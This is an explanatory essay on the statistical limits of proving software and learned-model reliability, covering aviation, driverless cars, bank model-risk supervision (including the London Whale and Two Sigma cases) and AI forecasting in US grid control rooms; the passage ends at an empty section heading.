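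Butler and Finelli's calculation also assumes a constant failure rate. They note that a rate that changes over time requires even more testing, because engineers have to estimate it separately for each period. This matters for learned models, whose errors can become more common when conditions change.

Littlewood and Strigini get a similar answer without the 95% convention. They consider an observer with no prior view of the failure rate λ, who treats all values as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the system will run for another t hours is

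∫ exp(−λ(t₀ + t)) dλ / ∫ exp(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, it must already have run for a billion, which takes about 114,000 years.

Highly reliable software may still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. They claim that nobody can know a system is this reliable until many copies have run for a long time.

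### Why finding and fixing faults isn't enough

Developers usually run a program until it fails, fix the fault and run it again, and the failure rate falls. Could they extrapolate this improvement to the target rate instead of waiting for billions of failure-free hours?

Butler and Finelli used data from six programs to estimate how much testing and fixing it would take to reach the failure rate required for flight control. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rate and extended it, and for this program the line reaches the target after 23 fixes. But the last fault would be so rare that finding it alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the estimated time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

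Testing finds frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that reaching an average of 289 units of running time between failures took 22 times that average in testing time, and reaching an average of 1,054 took 70 times that average. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

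A fix can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that engineers can be confident in a fix only after the program has run for a long time without the fix causing a failure. This is probably a bigger problem for learned models. A programmer who corrects one line can often argue that the rest of the program is unaffected, but retraining can change millions of parameters at once. If a firm retrains its model every month, it never has more than a month's record for the version in use.

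### Miles of driving

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same statistics to driverless cars for RAND, a research organisation. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show that their death rate is no higher. The table compares this with other targets, assuming 100 cars driving non-stop at an average of 25 miles per hour, or 100 aircraft flying non-stop.

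| Target rate | Failure-free record needed | Time for 100 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles | 1 month |
| 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 2 months |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years |
| 1 catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | 3,400 years |

These are minimum figures because they assume perfect performance. If driverless cars cause some deaths but are 20% safer than people, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing this at 95% confidence. If they are only 5% safer, they would have to drive 215 billion miles.

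In 2016, Kalra and Paddock knew of no driverless fleet as large as 100 cars. Fleets have grown since then, so the times in the table are out of date for cars, but the mileages are not. The table also shows that the requirement is reasonable for more common failures. A developer can test for crashes and minor injuries before launch, although people worry most about deaths.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish safety by test driving alone. They recommend simulation and limited pilot schemes, along with regulations that change as evidence comes in. Simulation is the cheapest way to add miles. But Littlewood and Strigini, revisiting their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), point out that engineers who rely on simulated tests have to trust the test setup and the program that decides whether each result is correct. For a driverless car,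 they also have to trust that the simulated pedestrians behave like real ones, including on the rare occasions when real ones do something strange.

### Predicting people at one in 100 million

Some engineers prefer to learn how uncertain other drivers' behaviour is and keep the car out of every path another driver might plausibly take. A car with a 99.9% chance of staying safe in each ten-second period would still have a safety violation about every three hours. *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (Cheng, Murray and Burdick, 2021) argues that the chance of a violation has to be below one in 100 million per planning period. The methods it reviewed had been tested at one in 1,000 or worse.

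Cheng and colleagues tested several kinds of model on drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. Each model saw two seconds of a car's movement and predicted a region that should contain its path, with a chosen probability of being wrong. They made the task unrealistically easy. Every test case had close matches in the training data, the models were told which lane each car would end up in, and only errors in the first two seconds of a prediction counted.

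Models based on a bell curve were reasonably accurate when the permitted chance of error was 1% or more. Below that, they often misjudged the probability of rare movements by several orders of magnitude. Mixing several bell curves didn't help. A method that assumes no shape did better for common movements, but it also became unreliable for rare ones because so few examples fell outside the region it predicted.

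With this second method, the smallest error probability that the model could predict accurately fell in inverse proportion to the amount of data. Cheng and colleagues extended the trend and found that accurately predicting an error probability of one in 100 million would take trillions of kilometres of recorded driving. Americans drove about five trillion kilometres in 2018. Extending a trend over so many orders of magnitude is risky, but the result is supported by a known mathematical lower bound, under which the data required by any method of this type must grow at least in proportion to 1/δ, where δ is the permitted error probability.

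The target of one in 100 million may be too strict for the prediction model alone, since a car that leaves its predicted region doesn't necessarily hit anything. Cheng and colleagues accept that a single component rarely has to be this reliable if others can catch its mistakes. They suggest combining learned predictions with rules of conduct, such as a ban on pretending to yield and then speeding up. The guarantee then depends on drivers obeying the rules, which some don't do.

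### Starting from prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as who built it, how, and whether the team's earlier systems worked. The obvious reply to the argument from testing is that this knowledge should count as evidence.

Littlewood and Strigini agreed in 1993 that prior belief in a program's reliability should count alongside test results, but found that it has to be very strong to make a difference. If a program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure and engineers can test it for only 1,000, they essentially have to believe it meets the requirement before they start testing. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini put more emphasis on the prior probability that a program contains no faults. Careful development and mathematical proof aim to remove faults, so they are better evidence that a program has none than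 that it has any specific failure rate.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* lets an engineer use a belief about a system's safety without specifying more than she can defend. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate. Here she might state only a 90% probability that the system has no dangerous fault. For the other 10%, she assumes whatever failure rates make the final result worst.

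Let θ be her probability that there is no dangerous fault. If there is one, the system fails at some unknown rate λ per hour. After t₀ hours without a failure, the expected failure rate is

(1 − θ)·E[λ·exp(−λt₀)] / (θ + (1 − θ)·E[exp(−λt₀)])

where E is the average over the possible values of λ. The quantity λ·exp(−λt₀) is largest when λ = 1/t₀, where it equals about 0.37/t₀. A much higher rate would almost certainly have caused a failure during the test, and a much lower one would do little harm afterwards. The denominator is at least θ. So whatever the engineer believes about λ,

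expected failure rate ≤ 0.37·(1 − θ)/(θ·t₀)

The table shows how long a test must run without failure to bring this limit down to one in a billion per hour. The first row is for the observer with no prior view, whose expected failure rate is 1/t₀.

| Probability of no dangerous fault before testing | Failure-free hours | Years for one system |
|---|---|---|
| No prior view | 1 billion | 114,000 |
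| 90% | 41 million | 4,700 |
| 99% | 3.7 million | 420 |
| 99.9% | 370,000 | 42 |

With a prior probability of 99.9%, 100 aircraft could complete the test in about five months of continuous flying, but that prior is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded on all n previous projects. An observer with no other information should give the next project a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding. This is about 92% after ten successes and reaches 99.9% only after 998. Even then, somebody has to establish that each earlier project met its target, which raises the same testing problem.

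The prior case for perfection is even weaker for a learned model, because a network that forecasts demand is certain to be wrong on some inputs and has no written rules that a reviewer could check line by line. The method is better suited to a small verified fallback paired with the model. Littlewood and Strigini mention that the probability of perfection is especially useful for such pairs, in which one of two different channels may be perfect.

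Suppose a learned model makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 demands, and engineers see a 1% chance that its fallback has any dangerous fault. Even if a faulty fallback failed every time the model did, both would fail on at most one demand in a million. To demonstrate the model's error rate, the engineers need about 30,000 demands without a dangerous error, which is practical for many systems. They also have to show that the monitor switches to the fallback in time.

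### Several different models

Another approach is to build several versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If three programs each fail on one input in a million, independently of one another, two or more will fail on the same input about 3 times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli calculate that such a system, running once a second, would have about a one in 100 million chance of failing per hour. Engineers could then reach an extremely low failure rate for the whole system by testing each program to a moderate failure rate.

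The calculation assumes that the failures are independent. Without that assumption, the same system's probability of failure could be anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 versions written from one specification and ran each on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, at most about 170 inputs should have caused more than one version to fail. The actual number was substantially higher, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level. Other researchers have since obtained the same result.

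Programs written by people who never spoke to each other can still fail together more often than independence would imply, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of these and on no others. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent across all inputs, two particular programs would fail together on one input in a million. If failures are independent only among the hard inputs, the two programs fail together on 1% × 0.1 × 0.1, or one input in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

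A second program still helps in this example, since the two fail together only a tenth as often as one program fails. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini say there is clear evidence that using different designs can be expected to bring some improvement over a single version. The size of the improvement is hard to establish. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours and the two fail together once in ten million. Butler and Finelli point out that a test could run for 100 years without showing a joint failure. The engineers might then conclude that the programs fail independently and claim a failure rate hundreds of times too low.

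Learned models seem at least as likely to share mistakes when trained on the same examples as when trained on separate ones. Cheng and colleagues think it may be fair to assume that errors in different sensors are independent, but not errors in predictions of human behaviour. Training the models on separate data would probably reduce shared mistakes.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with N-version programming again because language models make it cheap to produce many versions of a program. But if one language model writes every version, it may misread the same ambiguous sentence in the specification each time.

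### Asking less of the model

If engineers can't demonstrate a very low failure rate, they can design the system so that it doesn't need one. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that requires a lower failure rate then needs separate safety systems to reach it. Developers can demonstrate a rate of one in 10,000 by testing, since that takes about 30,000 demands without a failure.

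Designers haven't always required a demonstrated failure rate before relying on a system. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini noted that the protection system for a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a requirement 100 times stricter than for a similar system 20 years earlier. They say regulators could accept a less demanding target, at least at first. That would be a political decision about acceptable risk, and they would prefer people to make it openly instead of overstating the evidence.

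### Whether high-frequency trading escapes the problem

A fast trading model can make ten million predictions a day, and the firm running it can measure each one's error within seconds. Suppose the firm counts any error above 50 ticks as a failure and sees none in 250 trading days. By the rule of three, 2.5 billion predictions without a failure give an upper confidence bound of about 1.2 failures per billion predictions. After one year, this looks as good as the aviation target.

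The aviation target is a rate per hour, though, and a trading firm also cares about its rate of disasters over time, not per prediction. At ten million predictions a day, 1.2 failures in a billion means a 1.2% chance of a failure each day, or about three a year. Counting the 250 days without a failure gives the same figure, since 3/250 is 1.2%. Making more predictions each day therefore gives the firm no more evidence about its daily failure rate, for the same reason that Butler and Finelli's flight-control program has to be more reliable on each input when it handles more of them.

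Even this figure assumes that the predictions are independent. If the model makes a new five-second forecast every few milliseconds, each one overlaps with hundreds of others, and the firm scores consecutive forecasts on almost the same price movement. A whole day contains only 17,280 non-overlapping five-second windows.

The larger problem is that errors come in groups. A *market regime* is a period in which prices behave in broadly the same way, such as a calm month or a panic. If a model misjudges one moment of a panic, it will probably misjudge the next for the same reason. Suppose the firm has seen k regimes with m predictions in each, and any two errors within a regime have a correlation of ρ. The average of all the errors is then only as precise as the average of

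n_eff = k·m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. This number is the *effective sample size*. When m is large, it is close to k/ρ, however many predictions the model makes. If 2.5 billion predictions cover 20 regimes and the correlation is 0.1, the effective sample size is about 200. If the errors within each regime are perfectly correlated, it is 20.

For rare disasters, a count of regimes is probably the better guide, because a model that has never seen a panic may fail throughout one. After 20 regimes without a failure, the firm can claim with 95% confidence only that the chance of failure in the next one is below about 14%. A model that fails only in a type of panic that begins on one trading day in 500 would still have a 61% chance of getting through 250 days without a failure.

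Nobody can say exactly how many regimes a firm has seen, so an analyst who wants a larger sample can divide the same year into more of them. A firm could add older data, but records from before fast electronic trading are of little use for evaluating a model that reacts within milliseconds. The calculation also assumes that the next regime will resemble the ones on record, which may be false, especially if other firms' models react to the same prices.

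The evidence is much better for ordinary performance than for rare failures. If a model earns a small profit per trade in calm markets, a firm can confirm this within days or weeks and quickly detect when the profit disappears. A position cap also reduces the harm from rare failures. If the cap limits the loss from each failure to $400,000, the firm may accept one failure a year, and three years without a failure are enough to support a rate no higher than that at 95% confidence.

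The firm then depends on the cap, which is much easier to test than the forecast. A check on order value has a known right answer for every order, so engineers can run three million made-up orders through it in minutes. If the check makes no mistakes, they can claim an error rate below one in a million for orders like those in the test. The test orders must include cases such as a missing price feed, which disabled the warning about Citigroup's $444 billion basket.

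## Have independent experts challenge every important model: supervision in banking and trading

Banks use models to price loans, value trades and estimate how much they could lose tomorrow. Few of these models build up the long failure-free record that reliability engineers ask for, so bank supervisors rely on people as well as tests. Supervisors expect a bank to have experts who didn't build a model examine its design, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep doing both until the bank retires it. US agencies call this *model risk management*. *Model risk* is the possibility that decisions based on a model's output cause financial harm.

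Supervisors argue that each kind of check finds different mistakes. Suppose a bank trains a model to predict a share's price over the next minute, and one input is the current trading volume divided by the day's average. When the developer prepares the historical data, she uses the average for the whole day, so the model's input at 10 a.m. contains information about the afternoon. The model scores well on both the training and test data because both contain the same mistake. In live trading that information isn't available, so the accuracy disappears. More testing on the same records wouldn't reveal the problem, but a colleague who read how the input was calculated might spot it within minutes.

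### What the reviewers examine

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, divided validation into three parts in its *Bulletin 2011-12* (2011). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps all three.

The first is *conceptual soundness*. Reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions, choice of data and the developer's own tests. A learned model with millions of parameters has no formula to compare with a theory, and the agencies accept that measuring which inputs drive its predictions, or comparing it with other models, may be more practical. In the example above, a reviewer who found that most of the model's accuracy came from trading volume would have good reason to ask how the developer calculated it.

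*Outcomes analysis* compares predictions with results. It includes calibration checks and the back-test that banks run on their loss forecasts. *Ongoing monitoring* repeats the comparison as clients, products and markets change, so it is the part of validation most likely to catch distribution shift. When a model's results fall outside the range the bank has set, the bank considers adjusting or rebuilding the model.

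Banks also keep a *model inventory*, a record of every model in use or under development. It helps them find risks that reviews of single models would miss. Suppose 12 trading models all use the same estimate of market volatility, and each would lose $5 million if the estimate were badly wrong. Each validation report would describe a $5 million risk, but the bank could lose $60 million in a day. The agencies therefore want banks to assess the risk from each model and from all their models together, including where models share data, assumptions or methods.

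An accurate model can still cause a loss if it is misused. If a model accurately predicts how an order of 10,000 shares will move the price, a trader who uses it for an order of a million shares has no evidence that the prediction holds. The agencies warn that such misuse can make a sound model risky, and they expect reviewers to establish what a model is suitable for.

### Effective challenge

Supervisors want models to undergo *effective challenge*. In the letter that introduced its 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve defined this as critical analysis by objective, informed parties who can identify a model's limitations and bring about appropriate changes. It depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus rises with the trading desk's profits has a reason to approve the desk's models. One who cannot follow the code will approve them by default, and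 one whose objections the desk can ignore cannot get them changed.

The best argument for independent expert review is that a reviewer can ask questions that no test covers, such as what the model outputs when a price feed stops, or who would notice. A calibration check measures only one property, under the conditions in the data. Reviewers can also require a position cap or a fallback before approving a model, so this approach can include the requirements of the other approaches.

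The weakness of a bank's internal review is that the reviewer and the developer have the same employer and may share assumptions. Reviews also take time and skilled staff, which small firms may not have. It is hard to measure whether reviews work, because no one can count the losses a rejected model would have caused.

### The US guidance of 2011 and its replacement

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued their first joint guidance on model risk management, known as SR 11-7, on 4 April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2.

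| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Which banks | Any bank, in proportion to its use of models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Any method that turns data into estimates using statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory | Only complex methods of this kind, without simple arithmetic or rule-based software |
| How often to review | At least once a year | Depends on the model, its use and how often it changes |
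| Use before validation | Where data were lacking, with extra controls | Also for reasons such as urgent business need, with extra controls |
| Learned models | No specific mention of AI | Covers them, except generative and agentic AI |

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. SR 11-7 was not law either, but banks generally treated it as a requirement. Under a footnote to the new text, supervisors can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds that a bank never validated an important model therefore has to argue that the omission made the bank unsafe, which is much easier to show after a loss than before one.

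The agencies justify the change by saying that practices that suit one bank may be ineffective at another. Concentrating on important models also makes sense when reviewers are scarce. Suppose a bank has 1,000 models and 20 reviewers who each work 220 days a year. If reviewers divide their time equally, each model gets 4.4 days. If they spend 30 days on each of the 100 most important models, the other 900 get about a day and a half each. But the bank has to know which models are important, and that can change quickly. The agencies ask banks to watch for conditions that would make a minor model a major one.

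The provision for urgent use is reasonable if the extra controls don't depend on the model. A bank that needs a new pricing model immediately could limit the desk to a $5 million position instead of the usual $50 million until reviewers finish. This is still risky because the most urgent requests tend to come from desks already in difficulty.

The change also coincides with wider limits on what examiners may criticise. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the agencies to scrap those limits because they could obstruct oversight of risks that AI makes worse.

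### Generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 leaves out generative AI, which produces text, code or images, and agentic AI, which carries out a series of actions with little supervision. The agencies call both novel and rapidly evolving. The guidance does cover a network that predicts the next price move, because it is neither generative nor agentic. If the same desk lets a language-model agent read the forecast and decide what to trade, the guidance doesn't cover the agent, even though the agent could do more harm, and the bank has to rely on its general risk management instead. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) criticised this as leaving bankers to sort out the hardest questions themselves. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has called for an assessment of whether existing guidance on AI is fit for the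 future, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, announced that the three agencies would "in the near future" publish a request for information on banks' use of AI. Such a request gathers comments and imposes no rules. The agencies appear not to have published it by mid-November 2026. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described it as planned in July, and Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) doesn't list it among the regulatory steps taken by 16 November. The FDIC has issued a request that mentions agentic AI, but it concerns examinations of banks' computer systems, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

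The OCC acted alone on 4 November 2026, when it gave its examiners a framework for assessing generative and agentic AI. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Steptoe reports that examiners should judge a system mainly by the consequences of its actions, its autonomy and the quality of human oversight, and less by its technical sophistication. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore deserve more scrutiny than an advanced model that drafts internal memos. The OCC also recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if its behaviour changes with each update or instruction.

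Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that human approval may mean little at high volume. Someone who must approve 500 transactions an hour has about seven seconds for each. The framework points instead to kill switches, tested fallbacks and limits on how fast an agent can act, which are much like the controls trading firms already use.

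Examiners have started asking banks about their AI controls without waiting for formal guidance. In June 2026, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, they were asking banks whether they had kill switches. By October, Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that examiners were asking how banks limit, track and shut down AI agents. Both reports rely on unnamed sources.

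### Britain and the European Union

The Bank of England has remained stricter. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*, took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Its five principles cover identifying and ranking models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk. A named senior manager must take overall responsibility.

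SS1/23 also covers more than SR 26-2. The Bank asks firms to consider applying its principles to complex rule-based calculations that strongly influence decisions, while the US agencies exclude rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A large set of hand-written trading rules could therefore receive a full review in London but none in New York. The British approach is probably safer, because a wrong rule can lose as much money as a wrong prediction.

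High-frequency trading firms often aren't banks, so banking guidance doesn't apply to them. In the EU they fall under RTS 6, the technical standards that also require pre-trade controls. Each firm must review its algorithms, governance, emergency arrangements and overall compliance once a year and write a validation report. ESMA expects the report to state whether the firm complies with each relevant article. The risk management function leads the work, internal audit reviews it if the firm has one, and senior management approves it. A firm remains responsible for algorithms it buys, so it can't leave the assessment to the vendor.

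RTS 6 doesn't mention AI, and the EU's AI Act doesn't currently treat AI-based trading as high-risk. ESMA wants national supervisors to check how firms take AI into account in the annual assessment. It also points out that existing rules require compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of the firm's algorithms, which they can't have if nobody can explain how a learned model affects trading decisions.

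### When small changes add up

Under RTS 6, a firm must retest an algorithm after each material change. ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. As good practice, it says firms should consider new tests after certain changes, including retraining a machine-learning component. Firms must also approve, time-stamp and record every material change.

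ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to a large change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm adjusts a model every evening and tests only material changes, which it defines as those that alter the size of the model's trades by more than 5%. If every adjustment increases trades by 0.5%, none triggers a test, yet trades are 5.1% larger after ten evenings and 10.5% larger after 20. The firm can avoid this by comparing each new version with the last one it tested rather than the previous day's.

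An annual review works poorly for a model that changes every night. Between reviews, the firm uses about 250 versions, and the reviewers can examine only a few. They would do better to validate the retraining procedure itself, including which data it may use, which tests every new version must pass, and when the program goes back to an earlier version. The tests can run automatically each night, and the reviewers can decide once a year whether they are the right ones.

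It also matters how much a single review covers. ESMA found that some firms treat trading across many instruments and markets as one strategy, while others claim to have thousands of strategies. A firm in the first group could test a strategy only on its most heavily traded shares and then use it on shares that hardly trade.

### Back-testing a loss forecast

The best-established form of outcomes analysis in banking is a calibration check on *value at risk* (VaR). A bank with a 99% daily VaR of $100 million expects to lose more than that on only 1% of days. A year has about 250 trading days, so an accurate model should fail 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 times. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, turned this into a supervisory test in 1996:

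- up to four failures in 250 days put the model in the green zone;
- five to nine put it in the yellow zone;
- ten or more put it in the red zone.

The zone affects how much capital the bank needs. Under the 1996 rules, a bank needed capital of at least three times its average ten-day VaR. The multiplier rose to 3.4 at five failures and reached 4 in the red zone. For a bank with an average VaR of $300 million, a multiplier of 4 raised the minimum from $900 million to $1.2 billion. Later Basel rules base capital on a different measure but keep the three zones.

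If failures on different days are independent, the chance of each result follows from the binomial distribution.

| Actual coverage of a "99%" forecast | Expected failures in 250 days | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5 | 89% | 11% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19% | 81% |

An accurate model reaches the red zone, which starts at ten failures, about once in 4,000 years, so a red result is strong evidence that something is wrong. A green result is much weaker evidence that a model is accurate, because a model that fails twice as often as it should still lands in the green zone 44% of the time. The yellow zone is deliberately ambiguous. One accurate model in nine lands there by chance, so supervisors are supposed to ask for an explanation before they draw a conclusion.

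The test also counts failures without regard to their size or timing. With a VaR of $100 million, a loss of $101 million and a loss of $2 billion each count as one failure. Four failures in one week produce the same green result as four spread over the year, although the first pattern suggests that the model reacts too slowly when markets become volatile. A reviewer will learn more from the dates and sizes of the losses than from the zone.

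### JPMorgan's "London Whale"

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its surplus deposits, made the trades without using machine learning. The trades were so large that other traders called the man behind them the London Whale. The bank's task force reported on the loss in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations did so in March.

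JPMorgan followed the guidance, at least on paper. SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months, and an independent Model Review Group had to approve the bank's new models. In January 2012 the unit's VaR rose so far that it pushed the whole bank over its limit for several days. Executives raised the limit temporarily while the unit waited for approval of a new VaR model. The review group approved the model at the end of the month, and the unit's VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach, although the positions were the same. By the end of March their net size had grown from about $51 billion at the start of the year to about $157 billion.

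The task force found that the new model ran on a series of spreadsheets, which staff filled in by copying and pasting. To calculate the relative change in a rate, one formula should have divided the change by the average of the old and new values, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct result is 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gives 10/210, or 4.8%. The mistake probably halved the model's measure of volatility, which lowered the VaR.

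A full back-test would almost certainly have exposed a model this wrong. If daily results follow a bell curve and a 99% VaR is half as large as it should be, losses exceed it on about 12% of days, or 31 times a year instead of 2.5. Losses exceed a 95% VaR with the same error about 51 times a year instead of 12.5. The reviewers could have seen this by running the model on a year of past positions, but they accepted limited back-testing. Live results would have exposed the error slowly. If losses exceed the VaR on 12% of days, it takes about two months to reach the five that mark the yellow zone, by which time the positions had roughly tripled.

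The review group also knew that the spreadsheets needed manual work, but approved the model before the unit had automated them. The task force found some evidence that pressure from the unit had sped up the review. A developer in the unit had built the model, and the unit had an interest in a lower number. The group was independent and had the expertise, but it doesn't seem to have had enough influence to make the unit wait.

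People at the bank dismissed other warnings too. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the unit's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. Early that year, another of the bank's models put the portfolio's possible loss over 12 months at $6.3 billion, and a senior risk manager in the unit called the result garbage. The bank went on to lose almost exactly that amount. The match was partly luck, because the model estimated an extreme loss rather than the likely one, but the figure was too large to dismiss without finding out how the model had produced it.

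In early May, after heavy losses, the review group examined the model again and found problems. On 10 May the bank announced that it had returned to the old model, which raised the unit's reported average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. Four US and British regulators fined the bank a total of $920 million the following year.

The validation process missed a formula that a second person could have checked in an afternoon. Correcting the formula alone would not have stopped the trading, since the old model had already shown a breach in January and the bank had responded by raising the limit. SR 26-2 might not prevent a repeat, because it excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. A VaR model built in a spreadsheet is still a model, but a bank that wanted a shorter model inventory could easily overlook it.

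### Two Sigma's unprotected parameters

In the second case, the problem was weak control over changes to models, not mistaken validation. Two Sigma, a New York investment manager with more than $60 billion of client money, trades on the output of computer models. According to Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal*, the firm kept the code of its live models in a secure file that only its engineers could update. But it stored some models' parameters, the numbers that determine how the code behaves, in a separate database that staff could change without approval.

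Employees at a US hedge fund had recognised vulnerabilities in its investment models by March 2019, but the firm waited until August 2023 to address them, according to Singh, in *SEC settles charges against US hedge fund over investment model vulnerabilities*. Carlton Fields' *Builder of Investment Models Deviates From Blueprint* reports that employees had warned senior management. Between 2021 and 2023, one employee made dozens of unauthorised changes that affected 14 live models, which he or his subordinates had developed. The models moved away from their intended strategies, and as a result some clients lost about $165 million and others gained more than $400 million.

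In January 2025, the SEC (2025) announced a settlement in which Two Sigma, which had already repaid the $165 million, agreed to pay $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying wrongdoing. The guidance for banks doesn't apply to investment managers, so the SEC relied on the firm's duties to its clients and on failures of compliance and supervision. InvestmentNews' *NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M* quotes Sanjay Wadhwa, then the acting head of SEC enforcement, as saying, "Doing nothing for years is not the answer." The firm replied that it had reported the issue itself in 2023 and promptly compensated the clients who had lost money.

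A reviewer could have been right to approve one of these models before 2021, because the model changed afterwards. Monitoring might also have missed the problem. Overall, the changes made clients at least $235 million, so anyone checking the firm's total profit would have seen a healthy figure. Only comparing each model with its intended strategy, or each fund's earnings with what it should have earned, would have shown the problem.

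The Two Sigma case matters more for learned models than for hand-written ones. The code of a learned model may be short and standard, and almost everything that distinguishes a good model from a bad one lies in its fitted parameters, so a firm that protects only the code leaves the most important part exposed. When reviewers approve a model, a program can easily calculate a short digital fingerprint of its parameters, which changes if any parameter does. Before each session, the trading system can compare the model's current fingerprint with the approved one and refuse to start if they differ. Two Sigma's employees had found the weakness more than four years before the firm fixed it, so they lacked somebody senior who would act on the warning.

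## Define where the model may be used and keep an operator in charge: assurance in infrastructure

The organisations that oversee power grids and aircraft mostly accept learned models on three conditions. The owner must state the operating domain in advance, document evidence that the model works inside it, and leave the decision to a trained person.

The main argument for this approach is that an operator can check the conditions without knowing the forecast's error. The test results are a reasonable guide inside the domain, and when conditions fall outside it, the operator treats the forecast as a guess and relies on something else. The approach therefore depends on a domain that someone can check, tests that cover it, and an operator who can tell when to stop trusting the model.

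### Learned models in grid control rooms

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory reliability standards for the US power grid. Its November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations describes forecasting as an established use. NERC holds that a model may advise the system operator, who makes the final decision.

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, works in a similar way. It has two learned tools, one that forecasts how much charge the state's batteries will hold and one that forecasts the demand of large flexible customers, including cryptocurrency mines. Every hour, the tools forecast the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and the next week in hourly steps. If the batteries look likely to run down before the evening peak, staff have time to arrange other power.

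Each forecast is the average of seven types of model. Six of the seven usually consist of decision trees, which sort cases by yes-or-no questions and can't follow a trend far beyond their training data. If a heat wave pushes demand to a new record, those six will probably all forecast too low, and averaging them won't correct the error. This is a good reason to state an operating domain, and perhaps also for the separate neural network that ERCOT uses for some extreme weather.

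A third tool, still in development, will look for errors in market prices. ERCOT's staff found that most such errors came from faulty data entering the program that tells power stations how much to produce. They currently check for errors with hand-written rules, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. People were in charge of those checks, so a learned tool might well improve on human oversight here.

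Some uses ERCOT is considering go much further, such as having language models recommend emergency actions, including disconnecting customers, when operators are under stress. The same white paper warns that such models lack safety guardrails and have limited reliability in critical applications, and that few ERCOT staff have the training to develop machine-learning tools. An operator could then receive a recommendation during an emergency with no practical way to examine it. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the largest US grid operator, is more cautious and predicts that the technology will take a while to reach its potential.

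### What US regulators ask for

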